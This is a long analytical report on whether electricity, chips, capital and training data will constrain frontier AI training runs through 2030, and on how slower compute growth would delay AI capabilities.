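The sites now under construction point to slower growth in power. In the September table, the largest site in May 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW. Growth from 946 MW in June 2026 implies a doubling time of about 18 months. The earlier trend of 2.3-fold growth a year would give about 4,600 MW by May 2028. The largest site would then be about ten months behind that trend, which is close to a delay that matters for policy.

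Epoch AI fitted separate trends to past and future records and found that a single change in trend fits best between the two, with the doubling time rising to about 20 months afterwards. But it calls this weak evidence of a slowdown. The past trend rests on only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record. When Epoch AI randomly varied the power and dates within their likely errors, the past growth rate ranged from 1.5- to 2.9-fold a year. At the low end, the planned sites would show no slowdown.

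The list of future sites is probably also incomplete, because it includes a site only after construction has started. If another developer builds as fast as xAI did, a gigawatt site that opens in May 2028 could start construction as late as early 2027. However, the researchers believe they have found most of the record-setting sites due by 2028. A site twice the size of Fairwater Wisconsin would be hard to hide and would need power arrangements that normally take years.

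Planned dates can also slip. The 2025 forecast had Fairwater Wisconsin fully operational in September 2027, but its completion has already slipped by eight months. More delays like this would worsen the slowdown, while unexpected expansions like the recent one at Colossus 2 would reduce it. At 1,246 MW, Colossus 2 is now only about 10% below the old trend.

Better chips would make up for part of any slowdown in power growth. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that Meta's next large site, in Louisiana, will have 4.1 million H100-equivalents on 1,632 MW in early 2028. That is more than twice Colossus 2's computing capacity per megawatt. On this projection, the record for computing capacity would double about every ten or eleven months from mid-2026, compared with every seven months before then.

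A moderate slowdown at single sites by 2028 therefore seems more likely than not. This would not by itself mean that the industry had run short of power, because developers can also add sites and link them.

### The four ceilings of 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030 under four limits: power, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays in moving signals through a system). It assumed each run would last two to nine months.

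| Limit | Supply available to one run in 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across linked American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

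It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips.

The analysis estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's run used 16,000 H100s at about 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 MW in total. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation. The analysis also projected that chips would become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise about 200-fold, to roughly 6 GW.

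The forecast for total power already looks too low. It was about 30 GW for American AI data centres in 2030, but they will probably need 20 to 30 GW by the end of 2026. The forecast time for a large expansion of gas or solar power was three to five years from the decision to build. Colossus 2 was running on its own gas plants much sooner, although at a smaller scale.

Single-site power is on course to match the forecast. Fairwater Wisconsin's planned 2,263 MW of IT power would require about 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power, well within the forecast range of 1 to 5 GW. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, 40% utilisation and a 100-day run, a site of that size could perform 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP. Four more years of 40% annual efficiency gains would raise this to about 7 × 10^28, and extending the run to nine months would bring it almost exactly to 2 × 10^29. The central forecast remains physically possible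 at one site, but only if the owner fills the site with the newest chips and gives up most other uses of it for nine months.

### How large the biggest runs have been

It is harder to tell whether training runs have kept pace, because most leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use to train their models. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training at roughly 10^26 FLOP. The size of the sites gives another clue. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 from February 2025. At 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the whole site could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at the smaller size and 7 × 10^26 at the larger. Using 8-bit numbers would double both figures.

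At fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 405B, training compute would have reached 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, so the Grok runs were probably on or ahead of that trend. At the same rate, it would reach about 10^27 FLOP in late 2026. No published figure for a 2026 model shows whether any developer has trained at that scale.

At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 FLOP in about ten days and 10^28 in 100 days, so if the largest runs of 2026 turn out to have been smaller than the path implies, a shortage of power at one site will not be the reason. Developers also need their chips for experiments and for customers, and these uses compete with large training runs. More power could ease that competition, so the total supply of power matters more at present than the size of any single site.

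### Chips and memory

According to the 2024 analysis, advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory in one unit) and high-bandwidth memory limited chip production. High-bandwidth memory was still very scarce in late 2025. The predicted order of limits, power first and then chips, did not hold everywhere even then, because a buyer with power but no chips gains nothing from a bigger grid connection.

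Both shortages have slowed growth so far but haven't stopped it. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. If that total doubled every year, it would reach 480 million by the end of 2030, and a training run using 100 million, the middle estimate, would take about a fifth of them. If the total grew 2.3-fold a year, the run would take about a tenth. Chip supply would become the tighter limit if memory makers or packaging plants couldn't keep up with such growth.

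In China, chips already seem to be a tighter limit than electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. When that comparison appeared in early November, Horinger's IT power was about 242 MW, or 26% of Colossus 2's, so each megawatt at Horinger supported only a little more than a quarter as much computing as one at Colossus 2.

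Companies' purchases are better evidence of their shortages than their statements when lobbying for faster permits. Anthropic now uses New Carlisle and both Colossus sites, which belong to a competitor. It began using Colossus 2 in June 2026, the month the site passed a gigawatt. A developer that rents from a rival evidently doesn't have enough chips of its own already installed and powered. We can't tell from the deal whether the chips or the power would have been harder to obtain separately, and the difference may not matter much to a company in a hurry.

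### Money

Capital has not run out either. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. A project can also continue after a buyer withdraws. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft is now listed as the expansion's owner and user.

But the margin is shrinking. In June the same researchers expected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the five companies together would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had already reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share.

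To compare money with power as a limit, the costs below use Epoch AI's estimate that a typical AI data centre, including its chips, costs $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. They assume American GDP of about $31 trillion and leave out the replacement of old chips.

| Path for American AI data centres, from 25 GW at the end of 2026 | Capacity at the end of 2030 | Cost | Share of present GDP |
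|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, on-site plants on order and demand response | 148 GW | $0.9 trillion a year on average | 3% |
| Doubling every year | 400 GW | $6 trillion in 2030 alone | 19% |

Investors might pay for the first path, which needs about twice the share of GDP that the industry already takes. They could hardly pay for the second unless AI revenue grew enormously or computing became much cheaper to build. So even with unlimited electricity, the yearly doubling of AI's power use would probably end before 2030. A shortage of power plants would then be only part of the reason, and ending that shortage would speed AI up by less than the gap between 148 and 400 GW suggests.

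## Whether training data will run short

Public human-written text will probably become scarce for the largest training runs around 2029, about a year later than in the best-known forecast. If nothing could replace it, developers would be a few months behind by the end of 2030 and much further behind a few years later. They already have several ways to get more out of this text or replace it, but these work best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

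Training data may run short because the computation used for training is growing much faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while computation for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text, grows fourfold a year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concludes that data is "the true limiting factor", because developers can always add chips or train for longer. It adds that high-quality code, mathematical and medical text, and text in languages other than English are already very scarce.

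### Why larger runs need more data

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to learn how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. Earlier research had advised developers to spend most of any increase in computation on a larger model, so that with ten times the computation they would make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion.

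DeepMind tested whether a smaller model trained on more data would perform better. Its new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An older model, Gopher, trained with about the same computation, had 280 billion parameters and used 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

Their formula for the loss explains the result:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

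N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model leaves fewer tokens to train on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, because α and β are nearly equal. If both are 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

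As an example, take the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030:

1. If D is 20N, then 6ND equals 0.3D².
2. D is therefore the square root of 2 × 10^29 ÷ 0.3, or about 820 trillion tokens.
3. N is a twentieth of that, or 41 trillion parameters.

By the same rule, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens. A 2,000-fold increase in compute therefore requires only 45 times as much data, and if compute grows fivefold each year, the number of tokens needed grows about 2.2-fold each year.

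Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Overtraining uses up the available text sooner.

### How much text people have written

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text as of 2024:

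1. Google's index, which they used to measure the searchable web, has about 250 billion pages. The true number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.
3. Developers can use only 10 to 40% of this text without harming the model much, because the rest is of poor quality.
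4. Training on the usable text several times makes it worth three to five times as much.

This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. At the geometric midpoints of the ranges in steps 3 and 4, about 100 trillion of these are unique tokens of good text, and the rest are repeats.

Villalobos and colleagues then projected demand from the largest datasets of the time, which had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. They expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers used five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, they would exhaust the stock a year earlier.

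The same researchers had earlier estimated that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reported. It did not run out by then. Their later estimate also counts ordinary web pages, because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than hand-picked collections.

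Recent token counts help test the later forecast. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the successor, Kimi K2.5, on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for its V4 models. Two Korean models from August 2026 used fewer tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, or more than 15 trillion when counted with other developers' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion.

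If training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would have become about 58 trillion by 2026. The largest figure here is little more than half of that. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the largest published figure has grown by about 46% a year since then. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their token counts, and their datasets may be larger.

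DeepSeek's choices suggest that good text is not yet hard to find, despite the slow growth. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token, so its pre-training took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the rule of 20, a run of that size would use 5.6 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used nearly six times as many. A developer that was short of text would probably have used less. The comparison is rough, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from models that use all their parameters for every token.

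If the largest dataset grew 2.2-fold a year from 32 trillion tokens in mid-2026, it would reach 100 trillion in late 2027 and 400 trillion in the second half of 2029. At 46% a year, it would not reach 400 trillion until 2033.

### What running out would cost

A developer that ran out of new text could still train a larger model on the text it already had. The loss formula gives a rough estimate of how much this would help.

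At the best ratio of model size to data, and with α equal to β, the two reducible terms in the loss are equal. If data stopped growing, a larger model would shrink only one of them, so even an infinitely large model could remove only half of the reducible loss. With enough data, a developer could achieve the same reduction by increasing computation about 50-fold.

The next table shows how far a developer with a fixed dataset would fall behind one with plenty of data if both increased their compute fivefold a year. The calculation uses 0.35 for both exponents.

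| Time since data stopped growing | Increase in compute | Increase that gives the same loss with enough data | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5-fold | 4-fold | 2 months |
| 2 years | 25-fold | 11-fold | 6 months |
| 3 years | 125-fold | 20-fold | 14 months |
| 4 years | 625-fold | 30-fold | 23 months |

If text ran out in the second half of 2029, the lag would be about three months at the end of 2030 and would pass one year, the threshold for mattering, in 2032. If text ran out at the start of 2028, the lag would pass one year around the end of 2030. These figures are approximate because they are extrapolated from models thousands of times smaller than the ones in question, and because loss is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

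A shortage of text would therefore slow progress gradually, giving developers time to find substitutes. Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall progress.

### Why the range for 2030 is so wide

Epoch AI's 2024 data forecast of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens counted images, video and audio as well as text. Compute grows with the square of the data, so this 50-fold range in tokens becomes a roughly 3,000-fold range in compute, from 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The compute figures fit slightly better with two other token counts in the same analysis, 450 trillion and 23 quadrillion.

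To show how the top of the range could be right, Epoch AI worked through an example:

1. The web has 2 quadrillion tokens of text, about four times the central estimate.
2. It also has 40 trillion images and seconds of video. At 100 tokens each, these add 4 quadrillion tokens.
3. The total of 6 quadrillion doubles by 2030.
4. Developers discard 80% as poor, which leaves 2.4 quadrillion.
5. They train on the remainder ten times, for a total of 24 quadrillion, which Epoch AI rounds to 20.

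Every step is possible, but all of them have to turn out favorably. The number of tokens per image is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's central guess is 22, while one existing model, Chameleon-34B, uses 1,024. The count depends on how the software divides up an image, so a higher count doesn't mean a model can learn more from the image.

The low estimate matters more for 2030, because the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, roughly twice that estimate. If the low estimate is right, data could limit the largest run before power does, unless developers can get more use out of their data than Epoch AI assumed.

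### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues tested the effect of repeating training data by training about 400 models, some with up to 1,500 passes over the same text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

From these experiments they derived a formula for the effective amount of data, D′:

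D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The next table gives calculated values.

| Passes through the data | Worth in fresh data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 7.8 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

The ten passes in Epoch AI's example are therefore worth about eight, which lowers its total from 24 to about 19 quadrillion tokens. About 11 passes over 100 trillion tokens of good text would give the 820 trillion that the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run needs. That is more repetition than Villalobos and colleagues allowed for, and nobody has shown that it works at that scale. A companion formula for model size reduces the value of extra parameters when a model is very large for its data, so the run would gain less than expected from its size.

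Too much repetition can harm a model. Some of the models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 passes over the same data began to get worse partway through, because they memorised the text instead of learning general patterns. Their formula doesn't account for this decline.

They also added Python code to a limited supply of English text, which helped as much as doubling the text, even on tests that involved only ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from the same study that repeating text and adding code could make up for the loss of up to three-quarters of a text dataset.

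Kim and colleagues asked how much more a developer could learn from a fixed dataset with unlimited computation. They started with 200 million tokens and made two main changes to the usual method:

- They increased weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorisation. The best value was about 30 times the usual one for their largest models.
- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

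Five 1.4-billion-parameter models combined in this way did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much data. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised that figure to 5.17 times.

The method worked even better for further training an existing model in mathematics. A combination of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% across three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

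These savings in data take a great deal of computation. By a rough calculation, the five models together used about 10,000 times as much as the rule of 20 would assign to 200 million tokens. At fivefold annual growth, a frontier developer would need nearly six years to increase its compute that much. Smaller savings would take less computation. Kim and colleagues also trained a single small model that kept 83% of the benefit of an eight-model ensemble, so the result takes little computation to run but still a lot to produce. The largest dataset they used to train models from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, one 20,000th the size of DeepSeek's.

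Developers already train on their best text more than once. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), for instance, describes a model trained with a separate number of passes over each data source.

### Images, video and private text

Epoch AI's central estimate is that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they would add some 440 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated more, 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video, but still thought this too little to prevent a shortage. If a visual token were as useful as a text token, images and video would delay the shortage by about nine months on Epoch AI's estimate and 21 months on the higher one, with demand growing 2.2-fold a year. Audio would add little, at 50 to 100 trillion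 tokens.

It is uncertain whether images can teach a model what it would otherwise learn from text. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) claims that training on text and images together improves a model's performance on both, but it favours mixing in images early and in a lower proportion. To replace missing text on a large scale, images would have to make up half or more of the data. They made up 10 to 40% of the datasets that Epoch AI surveyed in 2024.

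Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people have also written about a quadrillion tokens of private text on social media and similar platforms, and about as many in messaging apps. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt that any developer could do so, because it would gravely violate users' privacy, much of the text is of low quality, and it is split among rival companies.

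Copyright affects the quality of training data more than the quantity. Epoch AI expects that developers will still have access to most of the web even if courts side with copyright holders, because few individual authors can prove that a developer used their work or afford to sue. Large publishers can sue, but several have sold licences instead. Restrictions would probably affect books and news most, which are among the best sources. Losing half of all usable text would bring the shortage forward by only about ten months.

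Paying people to write more would be possible but expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Those words would amount to about 88 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the good text on the public web.

### Text that models write

Models can write far more text than people can. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year.

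The simplest way to make training data with a model is to have it rewrite human text, so that the next model trains on the same facts in different words. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's Kimi K2, reports that the company had a model rewrite factual text in sections and turn mathematical text into something like a student's study notes.

Other developers generate new training text. The A.X K2 developers did this with stronger open models as well as their own. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models released in November, lists 5.3 terabytes of web and question-and-answer text and 16.3 terabytes of mathematics, code, reasoning, planning, games and rewritten text. The second group makes up about three-quarters of the total, but it includes both human and generated text, so the generated share could be much smaller.

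Good generated text costs computation. Epoch AI considered a developer that wants to train a new model with ten times the compute of its existing one, using only text from the existing model:

1. The existing model isn't good enough to write the text directly, but it does better if it reasons step by step. Epoch AI estimates that ten times as much computation per answer improves the answers as much as ten times the training compute would.
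2. By the rule of 20, the existing model has about a third as many parameters as the new one.
3. Generating a token normally takes two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six. With the extra reasoning, each token takes 20 operations per parameter of the smaller model, or about 6.3 per parameter of the larger one.

Generating the data would therefore take about as much computation as training on it, so total computation would double. At fivefold annual growth, that is a one-time delay of about five months. Epoch AI calls this estimate very speculative, because it knew of no developer that had used the method to pre-train a frontier model. But for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, DeepMind used about 100 times as much computation to simulate games as to train it.

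### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also make models worse. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a process now known as model collapse. If developers train each new model on the previous model's output, the text becomes more and more uniform and less like human writing.

When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in every 1,000 mentions an unusual fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes the 1,000 documents used to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case neither the successor nor any later model in the chain can learn it. Errors can also build up, because each model is trained on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were genuine text.

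The risk is greatest when generated text replaces human text over several rounds and nobody checks the generated text. If developers keep the original text in the training data, each new model is trained again on the unusual facts it contains. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and generated text reduced the problem, including Shumailov's own and a more optimistic one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

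Kim and colleagues found that text generated by one model can help train a better one. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and had it generate more text. Then they trained a new model of the same size on both the web text and the generated text. The new model's loss was clearly lower than the first model's, and about as low as they estimated a single, infinitely large model could reach when trained on the web text alone.

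This experiment shows that generated text need not cause collapse, even without any check on its quality. But it covers only one round with a small model, so slower damage could still occur over many generations. Developers have a good reason to keep the human text they have already collected, especially as more of the web comes from models.

### Tasks as training data

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text. Developers give a model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, the computer scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The scores add information the model did not have, which protects against model collapse.

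In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. That is roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human-written one.

Attempts at the same problem are less useful than fresh text, however, and a problem eventually stops being useful. The reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for V4 compares a model's attempts at each problem. If they all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Developers therefore need problems that a model can solve only some of the time, and they need harder ones as models improve.

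Models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, also need a training environment for each problem. Somebody has to set up the software, state the goal and write a test that the model can't pass by cheating. Developers mostly keep what they pay for this private, but suppose each task took a skilled person one day and cost $1,000. A million tasks would then cost $1 billion and occupy about 4,300 people for a year. A leading developer could afford this, since $1 billion is about an eighth of the yearly cost of a data centre with 1 GW of IT power.

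Models can also make some of the tasks. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 in real and artificial environments and built a large system to generate examples of agents at work. The data for K2-Horizon includes 3.3 terabytes of code reasoning and generated tasks.

The shortage has probably begun to shift from text to difficult, reliable training tasks. Epoch AI expects hard software problems with simple tests to become particularly valuable. But the supply of tasks, unlike the stock of old web pages, can grow quickly when developers pay for more.

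### Fields where answers are hard to check

No program can decide whether a legal strategy is wise or a novel is good. Developers can use another model as a judge, and Epoch AI argues that judging work is often easier than producing it, even for stories and research papers. But a judge's mistakes matter most on the hardest problems. The next table is for a hypothetical judge that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones.

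| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of accepted answers that are correct (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The judge produces a clean dataset if the model is right half the time, but if the model is right only once in 100 attempts, five out of six accepted answers are wrong. Generating more attempts doesn't change that proportion. A model learns most from problems it can't yet solve reliably, so a poor judge fails where new data would be most useful. Epoch AI also warns that the quality of generated data may stop improving when checks are imperfect, however much computation developers use.

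Some knowledge also has to come from the physical world. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on databases of structures that scientists had measured in laboratories. More computation could not have replaced those measurements. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will eventually have to learn from its own experiments and observations to surpass what people know about the world.

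A lack of data could therefore hold back AI in medicine, law or management while progress in programming continues. Skills that models learn in fields where answers can be checked may carry over to others, but nobody knows how far.

### Signs that data is binding

If a shortage of data were limiting progress, a model trained on repeated or generated text would do clearly worse than one trained with the same amount of computation on fresh human text. Models might also keep improving at mathematics and programming but hardly at anything else.

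The models published in 2026 show little sign of falling returns. DeepSeek more than doubled its dataset from the 14.8 trillion tokens that the data company Kili Technology reports for V3. Moonshot doubled the training tokens for its Kimi models within about six months and claimed that the new version could beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on several tests. But neither developer published an equal-compute comparison of fresh and repeated text at this scale, and both used less than a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP typical of recent frontier runs. A shortage would appear first in the largest runs, and developers reveal the least about those.

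There is some evidence that developers are shifting their training data towards checkable fields. The A.X K2 developers substantially increased the share of software engineering and agent data, and the Motif 3 developers put extra weight on mathematics, code and technical reasoning. They may have done this because adding more general web text no longer helped much, or because customers wanted better coding assistants. The A.X K2 developers say they were aiming for a model that could act as an agent, which fits the second explanation. The makeup of a dataset can't show which explanation is right, but test results could if models trained with more and more computation kept improving at programming while human judges saw no improvement in their writing or advice.

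## How much a slowdown in compute would delay capability

If the growth of training compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year at the start of 2027, the capability expected in 2030 would arrive one to three years late. The delay would be about one year if developers could keep improving their algorithms at the old pace without the extra compute, and about three if they could not. Limited evidence suggests a delay between these two figures.

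### Delays that stay fixed and delays that grow

If compute grew twofold instead of fourfold in 2027 and then returned to fourfold annual growth, developers would reach every later level of compute six months late. If growth stayed at twofold a year, the delay would keep growing. Compute would have grown 64-fold in the three years to the start of 2030 at the fourfold rate. The same increase takes six years at the twofold rate, so developers would not reach the level expected at the start of 2030 until the start of 2033.

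Better algorithms shorten the delay in capability. Suppose they cut the compute needed for any given capability threefold each year, whatever happens to hardware. Researchers multiply compute by this gain to get "effective compute". On the old path, effective compute grows 12-fold a year (4 × 3), or 1,728-fold by 2030. After the slowdown, it grows sixfold a year (2 × 3) and reaches the same level in 4.2 years instead of three, a delay of 1.2 years.

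If algorithmic progress instead depends entirely on compute, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year halves the number of doublings each year. Algorithmic progress then also halves on a logarithmic scale, from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year. Effective compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, and the delay is again three years.

The general formula is

delay = T × (ln G_old / ln G_new − 1)

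where T is the time from the start of the slowdown to the date when a milestone was due, and G is the yearly growth of effective compute before and after. The delay is proportional to T, so distant milestones slip further than near ones. The middle column below assumes that half of algorithmic progress, measured in logarithms, depends on compute.

| Milestone due at the start of | Algorithms independent of compute | Half dependent | Fully dependent |
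|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5 months | 8 months | 1 year |
| 2030 | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 3 years |
| 2035 | 3.1 years | 5.1 years | 8 years |

A power shortage alone would probably slow compute growth less than a fall from fourfold to twofold a year. With the grid supply and on-site plants estimated earlier, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year until the end of 2030 instead of fivefold. By the same formula, the capability otherwise expected at the end of 2030 would arrive six or seven months late if algorithms improved threefold a year regardless of compute, and a year late if their progress depended fully on compute.

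### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Most suggest it falls several-fold a year, but their error ranges run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

Researchers produce these estimates in two ways. Some pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Others fit a statistical model of compute, release date and capability to many models at once. Both methods lack data, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks (standard tests) soon become too easy. The first method can also give absurd results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed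 for the same performance would fall 240-million-fold in a year.

In 2024, Anson Ho and others published an estimate that pre-training software improves threefold a year, with a 95% range of 1.5- to 64-fold. The estimate assumes that all developers have equally good software at any one time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI overview, now guesses that the rate is tenfold a year when later training stages are included, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

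Hans Gundlach and other researchers at MIT have produced lower estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that progress ran at about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same.

At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that needed the least compute to reach each capability level. It measures how quickly developers can repeat what the leaders have done, partly by training small models on the output of large ones. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A leading developer whose compute has stopped growing has no larger model to copy, so the 60-fold figure is of little use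 for estimating delays at the frontier.

Estimates may agree by chance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique from February 2026, considers three estimates that imply costs halve every six to eight months. One concerns training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and the third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running finished models.

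The next table shows how each rate would change the delay to the level expected in 2030 in the worked example.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Source | Delay if independent of compute | Delay if half dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate for pre-training | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
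| 10-fold | Ho's guess for all training | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, for catching up | 0.4 years | 1.4 years |

If algorithmic progress depends fully on compute, the delay is three years at every rate. Choosing a different rate between 2.1-fold and tenfold changes the delay by at most about nine months, so the rate matters less than whether algorithmic progress depends on compute.

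### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from a small language model, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute the model needed. In total, the innovations they tested made it less than ten times as efficient.

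They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, while other innovations gave about the same benefit at every size.

The results, extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, explain a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and data found by Hoffmann and colleagues account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the apparently steady invention came from applying more compute to these two ideas. If progress were 2.1-fold a year and 88% of it slowed in proportion to compute, the delay in the worked example would be 2.8 years.

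However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning and did not test better training data.

Compute may also limit the discovery of new algorithms. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says many improvements work in small tests but fail in large ones. Others may look poor until someone tries them at scale. A developer with less compute can run fewer large tests and will probably misjudge some of both kinds.

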